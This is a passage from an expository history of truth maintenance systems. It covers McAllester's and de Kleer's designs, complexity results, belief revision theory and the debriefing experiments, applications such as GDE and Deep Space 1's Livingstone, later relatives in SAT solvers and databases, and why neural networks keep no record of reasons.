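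McAllester also offered a partial solution to the problem of choosing a culprit. In an optional version of the software, the programmer gives each premise a certainty, by default from 1 to 5, and a conclusion is only as certain as the least certain premise beneath it. When a contradiction arises, the system finds the premises responsible and considers only the least certain for retraction. If the programmer had given "ten" a certainty of 4 and "813" a certainty of 2, the system would retract "813". If several premises tie for the lowest certainty, the standard version prints them and prompts the user to pick one. This is better than choosing at random, but it depends on the certainties the programmer has to supply along with the clauses.

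Unit propagation does not find everything that follows from the clauses. Suppose the fair moves indoors if it rains or if the wind is strong, and the forecast says at least one of the two will happen. The fair will move indoors, but no clause has a count of one, so the system leaves "indoors" unknown. The manual gives an example of this form and a function that solves it. The function temporarily sets "indoors" to false, which makes both rain and strong wind false and so contradicts the forecast. "Indoors" must therefore be true. The program has to call this function to get the proof. In his later survey, McAllester described this limitation as a compromise between what the system can deduce and how fast it runs.

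### Working with several sets of assumptions at once

Both designs hold one set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer had been writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits, and he needed to consider rival explanations side by side. De Kleer (1986) says in *An Assumption-based TMS* that the new design "was born out of frustration" with the available packages.

De Kleer gives a puzzle in which *x*, *y* and *z* can each be 0 or 1, and the constraints reduce to *x* differing from *y* and *y* from *z*. The solutions are 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. A system like Doyle's can hold only one solution at a time, so a program has to switch between them to compare them. Switching is awkward because the only direct way to remove an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which then stays in the record permanently. De Kleer also thought that these systems responded too strongly to contradictions. If A and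 B conflict, a program should stop drawing conclusions from the two together, but it may still draw useful conclusions from each alone.

Interrupted work caused a subtler problem. In another of de Kleer's examples, a program takes *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and also assumes that *x* and *y* differ. It computes 1,000! (the product of all the whole numbers up to 1,000) from the values of *x* and *y*, but before it can compute 100!, it detects the contradiction and abandons the assumption that they differ. When it later returns to *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 without that assumption, the dependency records restore 1,000! at once, but not 100!, which was never computed. The program must then either carry on without 100! or rerun its rules and compute 1,000! again. De Kleer lists four remedies that programmers had tried and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

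His solution was to record, for every node, the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He called a set of assumptions an environment. A node holds in an environment if the problem solver's justifications lead to it from those assumptions, and the node's label is a list of environments in which it holds. (In this design an assumption is a starting point that the problem solver declares, and the justifications have no outlists.)

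### Labels on the A-to-G graph

The graph from the two-pass example shows how a label is formed. The graph's assumptions are A, B, C and D. E follows from A and B together, or from C alone. F follows from D and E together, or from G. G follows from F.

Each assumption's label contains just the assumption itself, so the label of A is {A}. For each of a node's justifications, the system takes one environment from the label of every node the justification uses and merges them, repeating this for every possible combination. E therefore gets {A,B} from one justification and {C} from the other. For F, the system merges D's only environment with each of E's, which gives {A,B,D} and {C,D}. G gets the same label as F. The justification from G back to F then produces only environments that F already has, so the process stops. Circular justifications need no special check here, because following a circle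 can never produce an environment that isn't already covered.

De Kleer required every label to meet four conditions, which F's label can illustrate:

- Consistency: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction. If the problem solver finds that C and D conflict, {C,D} has to go.
- Soundness: the node really does follow from each environment in the label. {D} could not be in F's label, since D alone doesn't give F.
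- Completeness: every consistent environment in which the node holds contains at least one of those in the label. With {C,D} missing for no reason, the system would wrongly report that F doesn't hold under C and D.
- Minimality: no environment in the label contains another. {B,C,D} would add nothing to {C,D}.

Under these conditions, F holds in a consistent environment exactly when that environment contains one of the sets in F's label, so the system can check whether F holds by comparing sets.

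In the previous section, retracting A sent E, F and G out and then brought them back. Here the problem solver switches from {A,B,C,D} to {B,C,D}. That set contains {C}, so E holds, and it contains {C,D}, so F and G hold. If the problem solver drops C as well, {B,D} contains no set in the labels of E, F or G, so none of these nodes holds. The results match those of the two-pass method, but no label has changed.

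Suppose the problem solver reports that C and D cannot both be true. The system records {C,D} as a nogood and deletes it from every label, along with any environment that contains it.

| Node | Label at first | Label after the nogood {C,D} |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} |
| B | {B} | {B} |
| C | {C} | {C} |
| D | {D} | {D} |
| E | {A,B} and {C} | {A,B} and {C} |
| F | {A,B,D} and {C,D} | {A,B,D} |
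| G | {A,B,D} and {C,D} | {A,B,D} |

F keeps only {A,B,D}. C and D both remain available, and E still follows from C, so the program loses only the conclusions that needed C and D together. The system doesn't have to choose which assumption to give up. The largest consistent environments are now {A,B,C} and {A,B,D}, and the program can keep working in both. If it eventually has to act on one of them, the problem solver must decide which, and the labels give it no more guidance than Doyle's graph did.

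Labels are particularly useful for diagnosing faults. Wotawa's lecture slides, *ATMS*, give the example of a coffee machine that should produce coffee if it has water and beans and someone has requested a cup. The program assumes all three, but no coffee comes out. {Water, Beans, Request} therefore becomes a nogood, and the label of "no beans" becomes {Water, Request}, meaning that if there is water and someone made a request, the beans must have run out. "No water" and "no request" get corresponding labels. Then someone confirms that the tank has water. The nogood shrinks to {Beans, Request}, the label of "no water" becomes empty, and only missing beans or a missing request can explain the failure.

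### What the labels cost

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, since each assumption is either in the set or not. For 20 assumptions, that makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A label is usually much shorter than this, because it lists only minimal environments. But it can still be very long. The largest collection of sets drawn from 20 assumptions in which no set contains another consists of all the sets of exactly 10, and there are

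20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

of them. An ordinary statement can have this label. Suppose the village fair has 20 volunteers, the program assumes separately that each will come, and raising the marquee takes any ten of them. "There are enough people to raise the marquee" then has 184,756 minimal environments, one for each group of ten.

The problem solver can cause this trouble without listing all these groups, just by counting through the volunteers one by one. "At least five of the first eight are coming" follows from "at least five of the first seven are coming", and also from "at least four of the first seven are coming" together with the eighth volunteer. Counting up to ten out of 20 this way takes 155 nodes, besides the assumptions, and 300 justifications. A justification-based system would store one status for each node, but the assumption-based system has to build long labels along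 the chain, ending with a label of 184,756 environments.

De Kleer and McAllester disagreed about how much this matters. De Kleer argued that it is hard to force the system through all 2ⁿ environments unless the problem takes about that much work to set up or has about that many solutions. He considered the design practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most combinations in the problems he had in mind are ruled out by conflicts among only a few assumptions. With 20 assumptions, a single nogood of two eliminates 262,144 environments, a quarter of the total. He also stored each environment as a string of bits, one per assumption, so that a computer could merge or compare sets quickly. McAllester replied in 1990 that the worst case is easy to produce, even with plain one-way justifications and no circles. The volunteer example supports his point, since it needs few justifications, but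 it also fits de Kleer's exception for problems with many solutions, since every combination of volunteers is possible.

Withdrawing a justification, as opposed to an assumption, also takes a lot of computation. De Kleer advised adding an extra assumption to any justification that might later prove wrong. If the justification from C to E used an extra assumption J, E's label would be {A,B} and {C,J}. To withdraw the justification, the problem solver declares {J} a nogood, which leaves {A,B}. But each added assumption doubles the number of possible environments. Deleting a justification directly takes even more work if it had helped to produce a nogood, because the system then has to restore any larger nogoods that it had dropped as redundant, and every label in the database may need repair.

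### Choosing between the three designs

The designs differ mainly in when they do their computation. The justification-based and logic-based systems update their beliefs each time an assumption changes. The assumption-based system does most of its computation when it receives a justification, and can then answer queries about any combination of assumptions.

| Design | What it stores | Cost of switching off an assumption | When to prefer it |
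|---|---|---|---|
| Justification-based | One-way justifications, with a status and one current support for each node | Grows with the part of the graph that may depend on the assumption | The program follows one line of reasoning at a time and seldom reasons from negations |
| Logic-based | Clauses, with a value of true, false or unknown and one supporting clause for each node | Grows in the same way | The program needs negation, or has to reason from the same constraint in several directions |
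| Assumption-based | Justifications, nogoods and a label for each node | No updating, only a comparison of sets for each question | The program needs all the solutions, or often compares sets of assumptions, and the labels stay short |

De Kleer wrote that his system is built to find all the solutions and needs extra effort to stop at a few, whereas the earlier systems are built to find one and need extra effort to find many. He did not present his system as a replacement for them. McAllester observed that precomputed labels save time while they are short, but that as problems grow, building them takes more time than they save. He added that even in diagnosis, a program that looks only for single faults doesn't need the full range of environments. A common compromise, which Wotawa calls focusing, restricts the labels to environments within a chosen set of assumptions, so the system keeps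 complete labels only for the possibilities the program is considering.

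## What theory showed and where the technique was used, 1985–2010

By 1986 programmers could choose among three designs of truth maintenance system, but they had little theory about what each could do quickly. Kean and Tsiknis (1990), in *Assumption Based Reasoning and Clause Management Systems*, complained that researchers had put a lot of effort into building such systems and very little into formalizing them. The results of those years showed which parts of retraction are hard. Meanwhile, philosophers were arguing about whether a rational thinker should keep a record of reasons.

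### Why outlists make updating hard

Doyle's update procedure could run forever, and the trouble came from outlists. Charles Elkan explained why in 1990. As Ben-Eliyahu (1996), in *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, reports, Elkan showed that finding an acceptable set of nodes for Doyle's justifications is the same task as finding a stable model. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz had defined stable models in 1988 to give a meaning to logic programs that contain "not". Their definition works as a test of a guess:

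1. Guess which nodes are in.
2. Delete every justification that has one of those nodes on its outlist.
3. Erase the outlists of the justifications that are left.
4. Work out what follows from them. The guess is acceptable if the result matches it exactly.

In an example from Ben-Eliyahu, a program has the premise that an animal is a lion. Lions are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded. A mammal lives on land unless "abnormal" is in, as it would be for a dolphin. The animal is female unless "male" is in, and male unless "female" is in. Every acceptable set contains "lion", "mammal", "warm-blooded" and "lives on land", so the program has to guess only the animal's sex.

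| Guess | Justifications left for the sex | What follows | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | both | female and male | no |
| female | the one for "female" | female | yes |
| male | the one for "male" | male | yes |
| both | none | neither | no |

Testing one guess is fast because only plain justifications are left after step 3, but the number of guesses is a problem. Suppose the village fair has 30 stallholders, each with a morning or afternoon slot. The program gives each stallholder a "morning" node that holds if "afternoon" is out, and an "afternoon" node that holds if "morning" is out. This produces 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 acceptable sets, one for each timetable.

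Some combinations are forbidden. For example, having the baker and the florist in the morning and the band in the afternoon would overload the power supply. Each forbidden combination justifies a node called "trouble". Another node, X, has the justification (SL (trouble) (X)). If "trouble" is in, X can't consistently be in or out, so no acceptable set contains "trouble". An acceptable set therefore exists only if some timetable avoids every forbidden combination.

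Any problem of this kind, known as satisfiability, translates into justifications in the same way. Finding an acceptable set is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also provide a fast method for satisfiability. Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

This is the worst case, and many programs are far from it. If no circle of justifications passes through an outlist, there is exactly one acceptable set, and a program can find it in linear time. Doyle's example of the Wednesday meeting has no such circle. Ben-Eliyahu also shows that if *k* nodes appear on outlists, there are at most 2ᵏ acceptable sets. A program with thousands of nodes but only five on outlists would have at most 32 guesses to test.

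### Long labels and small deletions

De Kleer and McAllester had disagreed about how often the labels of an assumption-based system grow too long. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) supported McAllester's side by proving that, for almost all Boolean expressions, the number of minimal environments grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. Its worst-case example is parity, the problem of determining whether an odd number of the switches in a row are on. For 20 switches, the problem solver needs to report only 81 plain justifications, but the label of "odd" contains 2¹⁹ = 524,288 environments. A justification-based system can find one solution in time proportional to the number of switches.

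Despite the words "almost all", the theorem is weak evidence about typical programs. The phrase refers to all Boolean expressions, weighted equally, and plain one-way justifications can express only a vanishingly small share of them.

Another difficulty remains even when the justifications are plain and the record is complete. Suppose a program learns that a conclusion Z is false and has to withdraw as few premises as possible to put it out. Z has six justifications, each using two premises:

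- A and B
- A and C
- A and D
- B and E
- C and F
- D and G

The program must withdraw at least one premise from every pair. Withdrawing B, C and D is enough to break all six pairs. If the program starts with A because it appears in three pairs, it must withdraw four premises, since the last three pairs still need one withdrawal each.

Choosing the smallest deletion is the vertex cover problem, with each premise as a point and each pair as a line between two points. Richard Karp proved this problem NP-complete in 1972. Every vertex cover problem translates into justifications this way, so the choice is NP-hard even with a perfect record of where Z came from. Provan proved that finding the smallest collection of environments that explains the evidence is also NP-hard, even when the program already has every label.

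If the deletion need not be the smallest, a program can withdraw all seven premises and then restore them one at a time, skipping any that would bring Z back. This takes one update per premise and leaves three or four withdrawn, depending on the order.

Doyle's program had to choose a culprit without information about which belief mattered more, but here the choice is still hard even though the goal is completely clear.

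### Beliefs without recorded reasons

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of conditions for rational changes of belief, now called the AGM postulates after their initials. The main idea of their theory is also to change as little as possible, but the theory keeps no record of the reasons for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces belief revision to two research traditions. One is the computer science work on updating databases, and the entry describes Doyle's system as important in that work.

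Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, summarizes the theory. A state of belief is a set K of statements, usually one that already contains everything that follows from it. Three operations can change it:

- Expansion adds a statement and its consequences, even if the result is contradictory.
- Contraction removes a statement.
- Revision adds a statement and keeps the result consistent. It is equivalent to removing the statement's negation and then adding the statement.

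Logic alone doesn't determine the result of a contraction. If K contains two unrelated statements P and Q, a thinker can give up "P and Q" by dropping either one. The postulates therefore only restrict the result. There are six basic ones for contraction:

1. Closure: the result contains everything that follows from it.
2. Inclusion: contraction adds no new beliefs.
3. Vacuity: removing a statement that K doesn't contain changes nothing.
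4. Success: the statement is gone afterward, unless it is a logical truth.
5. Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent statements has the same result.
6. Recovery: adding the statement back restores every belief that was lost.

Recovery conflicts with the way a truth maintenance system behaves. Suppose a clerk tells the fair organiser that the van is carrying the marquee, so she also believes that it is carrying something. She then learns that the clerk was guessing, and gives up both beliefs. Later the driver mentions that the van isn't empty. According to the recovery postulate, believing again that the van is carrying something should also restore her belief that it is carrying the marquee, although nobody has given her a new reason for that. In Doyle's system, "the van is carrying the marquee" would stay out. (The encyclopedia notes that recovery fails in related theories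 that start from a smaller set of beliefs and derive the rest.)

To choose among the permitted results, Gärdenfors ranked statements by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant a thinker is to give them up. The ranking has to satisfy five conditions: it is transitive; if P implies Q, Q ranks at least as high as P; "P and Q" ranks at least as high as one of its parts; statements the thinker doesn't believe rank lowest; and only logical truths can rank highest.

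The ranking then determines every contraction, and so serves the same purpose as recorded reasons. When a thinker gives up P, a belief Q survives if "P or Q" ranks higher than P. Doyle retells an example of Gärdenfors's in which someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, then gives up the belief about the rain. If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" ranks higher than "it is raining", so the belief about the hat survives. If he wears it only because of the rain, the two rank equally, and the belief about the hat is given up too.

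### Harman's argument and the debriefing experiments

Philosophers call Doyle's approach a foundations theory. It holds that a belief is rational only if a non-circular argument from basic beliefs supports it, so a thinker should give up the belief when the last such argument fails. A coherence theory holds that a belief is rational as long as it fits with the thinker's other beliefs, wherever it came from.

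The best-known case for coherence is Gilbert Harman's 1986 book *Change in View*. In a review of it, Feldman (1989) sets out the argument, which runs in five steps:

1. A foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief that no longer has an adequate one.
2. In general, people can't remember their justifications.
3. They shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need.
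4. A foundations theory therefore implies that people should abandon most of their beliefs, which is implausible.
5. People should instead abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

Harman relied on psychology experiments for the second step. A chapter of his book *Change in View*, reprinted as Harman (2008), cites both Doyle's 1979 article and a 1982 survey of such experiments by Lee Ross and Craig Anderson. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports one of these experiments. The experimenters gave people false scores on an unfamiliar task, telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. The participants still judged their own ability partly by the false scores.

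Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested a more general belief. They showed Stanford undergraduates case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for some students and the cautious one for others. Each student wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told most of them that the cases were fictitious, that other students had seen the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship.

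All the students then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Learning that the cases were invented weakened the students' belief but did not remove it. Among those who had seen the risk-taker succeed, the average gap between the two estimates was 51.8 percentage points if they still believed the cases and 36.0 if they knew the truth, compared with 25.5 in a control group that had seen no evidence.

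The experimenters' explanation makes this weaker evidence for Harman. They thought the students had worked out why risk-takers might do well, and that this account continued to support the belief after the cases were withdrawn. A truth maintenance system would treat the account as an alternative support and correctly keep the belief in. Ross and colleagues also found that false beliefs about one's own ability generally disappeared when the experimenters explained how such beliefs persist.

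Feldman used a similar point against Harman's first step. He could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right, and this gave him a new justification for the belief. He thought that a belief is unjustified if it lacks even this kind of support, such as a belief that next Sunday will be sunny. Godden (2012) argues in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* that the persistence is irrational even by Harman's own rule, since the experimenters had positively undermined the participants' reasons.

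### Doyle's reply

Gärdenfors added two objections in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990). He called it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and thought the benefits were small because people rarely lose a justification. He also argued that an entrenchment ranking might already contain the information about reasons, which would make a separate record unnecessary.

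Doyle answered in 1992 that a useful program does not have to reason as people do. A program that records reasons doesn't have to act on them every time. To imitate Harman's rule, the programmer could give every belief an extra justification that holds unless someone has directly challenged the belief. The noon arrival would then stay in after the highways office withdrew its report. The drawback is that such a belief would never go out merely because its original reasons had failed.

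Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much computation belief revision requires. With plain justifications, an update takes at worst time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much less. With outlists, it takes at most exponential time. Revising beliefs with a fixed ranking can also take exponential time, and the ranking would have to change as a program learned new things.

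Doyle also found a flaw in the best available method for recovering reasons from a ranking. The method counts P as a reason for Q if giving up P would mean giving up Q too. The fair organiser has two reasons for wanting her volunteers to come, the marquee and the chairs. If she lost one reason, she would still want them to come for the other, so the method counts neither as a reason. It fails in just the cases where a program needs to identify alternative support.

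Doyle left open whether the coherence theory or the foundations theory could fully reproduce the other. Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved them equivalent. His proof doesn't show which kind of information is easier to obtain. A program without a dependency graph could in principle revise its beliefs using a ranking, but somebody would have to supply the ranking. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision*, continued the dispute by questioning whether the postulates were a fruitful approach.

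### Circuits, expert systems and a spacecraft

Programmers found the technique most useful for diagnosing faults. Provan describes a circuit given to GDE, a diagnosis program built on an assumption-based system. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 outputs 12, but A1 outputs 10.

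GDE assumes separately that each of the five parts works. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would read 12, so {M1, M2, A1} is a nogood. If M3 and A2 work, A2's reading of 12 means that M2 must be outputting 6. If M1 and A1 also worked, A1 would again read 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a nogood. At least one part in each nogood must be faulty, which leaves four minimal explanations: M1 alone, A1 alone, M2 with M3, or M2 with A2. Provan warned that the number of assumptions grows with the circuit, which strictly limits the size of circuit that GDE can analyze unless the user divides it into levels.

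Companies also sold the technique in expert-system shells, general-purpose tools for building programs that do specialists' work. In *Comparative Evaluation of Three Expert System Development Tools*, Laurent, Ayel and colleagues counted KEE from IntelliCorp and ART from Inference Corporation among the most powerful available. According to the reference article *Knowledge Engineering Environment*, KEE let users set up alternative "worlds" with different facts and used an assumption-based system to detect inconsistencies. ART had a similar feature called viewpoints.

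The most ambitious use was Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center that flew on the Deep Space 1 probe and took part in a test of onboard autonomy in May 1999. It compared the spacecraft's readings with a logical model of its parts and searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain any mismatch. Its designers, Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak, adapted a logic-based truth maintenance system for the task. They changed the retraction procedure because the standard one spent too much time withdrawing statements that it then restored.

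Provan wrote that most users of assumption-based systems struggled to express their problems in a way that kept the program fast, and that the literature never mentioned this. Kean and Tsiknis called de Kleer's program highly customized and complex, and noted that he himself admitted that choosing heuristics to speed it up was an art. In *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, Doyle and Wellman (1990) objected that existing systems chose revisions arbitrarily and enforced consistency and well-founded support everywhere. They argued that the planner of a large operation may want to revise only the parts worth the effort.

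The name "truth maintenance" became less common in the 1990s. These complaints and a shrinking market probably both contributed. KEE and ART first ran on Lisp machines, specialized computers whose sales collapsed at the end of the 1980s, and interest in expert systems declined soon afterward. Part of the technique survived in rule languages, where it was still called truth maintenance. In CLIPS, which NASA began developing in the 1980s, a programmer can mark a rule's conditions as "logical", and CLIPS withdraws the rule's conclusion if those conditions later fail.

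### The same ideas under other names

Most of the technique survived in other fields. The earliest programs for computing stable models drew on Doyle's and de Kleer's systems, and later ones led to a programming method called answer set programming.

Satisfiability solvers use the closest relative of dependency-directed backtracking. These programs look for a way to make every clause in a list true, and engineers use them to check chip designs and software. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented GRASP, a solver that learned a new clause from each conflict. Doyle's meeting shows how this works, if the solver starts with three clauses:

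1. Not ten, or not room 813.
2. Room 813, or room 801.
3. Not ten, or not room 801.

The solver guesses "ten". Clause 1 then rules out room 813, and clause 2 forces room 801, which violates clause 3. The solver has stored the clause that forced each forced value, so it can trace the conflict back. Combining clauses 3 and 2 gives "not ten, or room 813", and combining this with clause 1 gives "not ten". The solver adds "not ten" to its list and never tries ten o'clock again. Learned clauses like this one take up memory, so solvers regularly discard the less useful ones. Discarding them is safe because they all follow from the original list.

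Database researchers developed their own version of two-pass retraction. A database may store the results of a query, such as every pair of towns connected by bus, directly or with changes. When a route closes, the program has to update the stored pairs. Ashish Gupta, Inderpal Singh Mumick and V. S. Subrahmanian published a method for this in 1993, now called delete-and-rederive. The program first deletes every pair that might have depended on the closed route, then restores the pairs it can still derive. It doesn't need stored justifications, because it can rerun the query's rules to find what depended on the route.

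Databases can also store the reasons themselves. In 2007 Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced provenance semirings, which attach an algebraic expression to each result. Multiplication means that a derivation used several facts together, and addition means that there were alternative derivations. In the A-to-G graph, E follows from A and B together or from C alone, so its expression is

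A·B + C.

F follows from D and E, which gives

D·(A·B + C) = A·B·D + C·D.

(This leaves out the circle between F and G, which would make the sum infinite.) To retract A, the program replaces A with 0 and the other letters with 1. F then equals 0 + 1 = 1, so it still holds. Setting every letter to 1 gives 2, the number of derivations of F. The two terms also match the two environments in de Kleer's label for F, {A,B,D} and {C,D}. But the algebra keeps some derivations that a label would omit. If E also followed from B and C together, its expression would gain the term B·C, but its label would omit {B,C} because it already contains the smaller set {C}.

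Like EL, all these programs draw inferences in separate steps from statements or rows that they can identify, so writing a dependency record takes little extra work, although storing a long one takes memory. A satisfiability solver, for example, must find the clause that forces a value before it can set the value, so it already has the clause to record. Doyle argued similarly in 1992 that reasons are easier to supply than rankings because they "correspond directly to the structure of the inference". These points assume that the program that draws an inference can also record it. According to a later argument, language models do not satisfy this assumption.

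## Neural networks that keep no record of reasons, 1986–2023

A truth maintenance system relies on a problem solver that reports each inference as it draws it. To run such a system on a trained neural network, a programmer would need equivalent reports from a program that computes with numbers instead of statements. The designs described so far imply three conditions:

1. Something has to stand for each statement, as a node does, so that a program can look up whether the network currently accepts "the coast road is open".
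2. A record has to list which sets of statements together suffice for another statement, and keep alternative sets apart.
3. The record has to govern the belief, so that changing the record changes what the network accepts. Editing a mere description of a belief retracts nothing.

### What anyone can read from a network

Anyone who has a trained network's parameters can inspect all of its numerical dependencies. Every activation is a known function of the inputs and the parameters, so they can recompute it and calculate exactly how much the output would change if one number changed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call this "perfect low-level access" in their philosophy paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

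Neural networks lack a dependency graph over statements. Suppose a unit in a network adds up its inputs and switches on when the total reaches 1. The inputs "the van left at nine" and "the coast road is open" each contribute 0.6 when true. The unit needs both, so they act as joint premises. If each contributed 1.2 instead, either would be enough, and they would be alternatives. The connections are the same in both cases, and only the size of the contributions differs.

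This is easy to work out with two inputs. With 100 inputs that contribute 0.02 each, any 50 of them switch the unit on, and there are about 10²⁹ different sets of 50. The arithmetic fits on one line, but no computer could store a list with a justification for each set. If the contributions all differed slightly, there might be no short summary such as "any 50 of these 100".

The example also relies on named inputs. In a language model, the inputs are fragments of words, and the training program assigns no meaning to the units between input and output. A statement might correspond to a pattern spread over thousands of activations, or to nothing specific in the network.

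The parameters do govern the output, since changing them changes the model's answers. But they aren't a record over statements, so they don't show which numbers to change in order to withdraw "the coast road is open" along with its consequences. (Researchers who tried to change single facts inside language models later ran into this problem.)

### Degrees of belief and rule strengths

Using numbers doesn't in itself prevent a program from keeping a record of reasons. Falkenhainer (1986), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, replaced "in" and "out" with degrees of belief in a justification-based system. Each node has one number for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it. The rule that birds fly, for example, might carry 0.90 for and 0.05 against. The system combines evidence by Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for pooling evidence from independent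 sources. When there is no evidence against a statement, two supports of strength *a* and *c* combine to give

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

Supports of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the source of the 0.5 is withdrawn, the system inverts the formula and gets 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, the support from the other source alone. It then passes the change to the nodes that depend on this one, and stops when the changes fall below 0.001.

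Falkenhainer's system meets all three conditions, because it keeps a separate link for each source of support and calculates every belief from those links. But it handles circular support less well than Doyle's system, where one valid justification is enough and further ones add nothing. In Falkenhainer's system, every support raises the belief, so if B supports C, C supports D and D supports B, B's own evidence is counted again and makes B look more certain. Falkenhainer's program therefore rejected circular links with an error message. Shortcuts caused a similar problem, since a program containing "A implies B" and "B implies C" could add "A implies C" and raise its belief in C without any new evidence.

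Other researchers added probabilities to assumption-based systems, and Ramoni and Riva used a logic-based system in *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (1994). The problem solver still supplied the links in all these programs.

Fu (1988), in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, went a step further and treated a set of rules as if it were a neural network. Each premise or conclusion became a node, each rule a connection, and the strength of the rule the weight of that connection. When an expert corrected one of the program's conclusions, the program could then find the rules at fault by backpropagation, the usual method for working out how much each parameter contributed to an error. It changed the strength W of a rule by

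ΔW = *r* × (T − O) × dO/dW,

where T is the correct degree of belief in the conclusion, O is the program's own, dO/dW is how fast O changes with the rule's strength, and *r* sets the size of the step. For an intermediate conclusion, which the expert doesn't correct directly, the program added up the errors of the conclusions it supported, weighted by the strengths of the rules between them. It deleted any rule whose strength fell below a threshold.

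Fu tested this on 50 rules for diagnosing jaundice. In ten experiments, he added between one and ten wrong rules written by a medical expert, then trained the program on 20 cases. Average accuracy on those cases rose from 78.5% to 95.5%. In the experiment with ten wrong rules, training removed eight of them. Training did not delete a correct rule in any experiment. Since Fu measured accuracy on the same 20 cases he used for training, the figures don't show how well the corrected rules would have worked for new patients.

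Fu's network had a node for every statement because a programmer had written the statements beforehand. Training could weaken or delete rules, but inventing new ones was impractical because it would have required connecting every node to every other node. Training also differed from retraction because it changed a rule for all future cases, while the fair organiser needed to withdraw one report and keep her rules about vans.

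### Reading rules out of trained networks

In the 1990s researchers tried to recover rules from networks after training. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with rules that biologists had already worked out and built a network with units for the rules' conditions and conclusions. They trained the network on examples, then extracted the revised rules from it. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene.

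Earlier methods searched each unit for every set of inputs that was certain to switch it on. A unit with *n* incoming links has 2ⁿ such sets to consider, so the search quickly becomes impractical. Towell and Shavlik looked instead for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Their algorithm has six steps:

1. For each unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
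3. Remove any group that can never decide whether the unit switches on, or that never did so for a training example.
4. Retrain the units' thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule, with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to a rule without weights.

In one example, a unit has seven incoming links, three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One large link and all four small ones add up to 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too little, while two large links alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. The small links therefore never make a difference, and the algorithm drops them. The resulting rule is "if at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold, the unit is on". A truth maintenance system could store this as three alternative justifications with two premises each.

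The extracted rules classified new DNA sequences about as accurately as the networks. On the training examples, the rules matched the network's answer 99% of the time for promoters and 93% of the time for a second task, finding the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out when making proteins. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time on the first task and 31% on the second. The networks made few errors on these examples, so those two percentages are based on few cases, but they suggest that the rules were a better guide to the task than to the network's mistakes, which someone looking for a faulty reason would want to trace.

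To name their extracted rules, Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training had left the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. They found that this was usually true in their networks, which they had built from rules. They called extraction from networks in general extremely difficult. The extracted rules did not control the network, so deleting one did not change the network's answers. A programmer could discard the network and run the rules instead, but would then have an ordinary rule-based program.

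*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes another approach, Craven's TREPAN algorithm, which builds a decision tree from a network's outputs for chosen inputs, without examining the network's internals. This works with any network, but the tree only connects inputs to outputs and contains no intermediate conclusions that someone could retract.

Checking an extracted rule is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied rules of the form "if the input has this property, the output has another", including M-of-N rules. He proved that deciding whether such a rule always holds is co-NP-complete, both for networks that replace negative totals with zero and for simple on-off networks. One input that breaks the rule refutes it, and a program can check that input quickly. To confirm the rule, the program has to establish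 that no such input exists, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

Wurm's proof uses satisfiability, the problem behind the difficulty with Doyle's outlists. For any satisfiability problem, he builds a network whose output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 if and only if the problem has a solution. The rule "for these inputs, the output stays below 1" is therefore true exactly when there is no solution. This is a worst-case result, and many rules about real networks may be easier to check. A truth maintenance system doesn't have to check such rules, since it accepts whatever justifications the problem solver reports.

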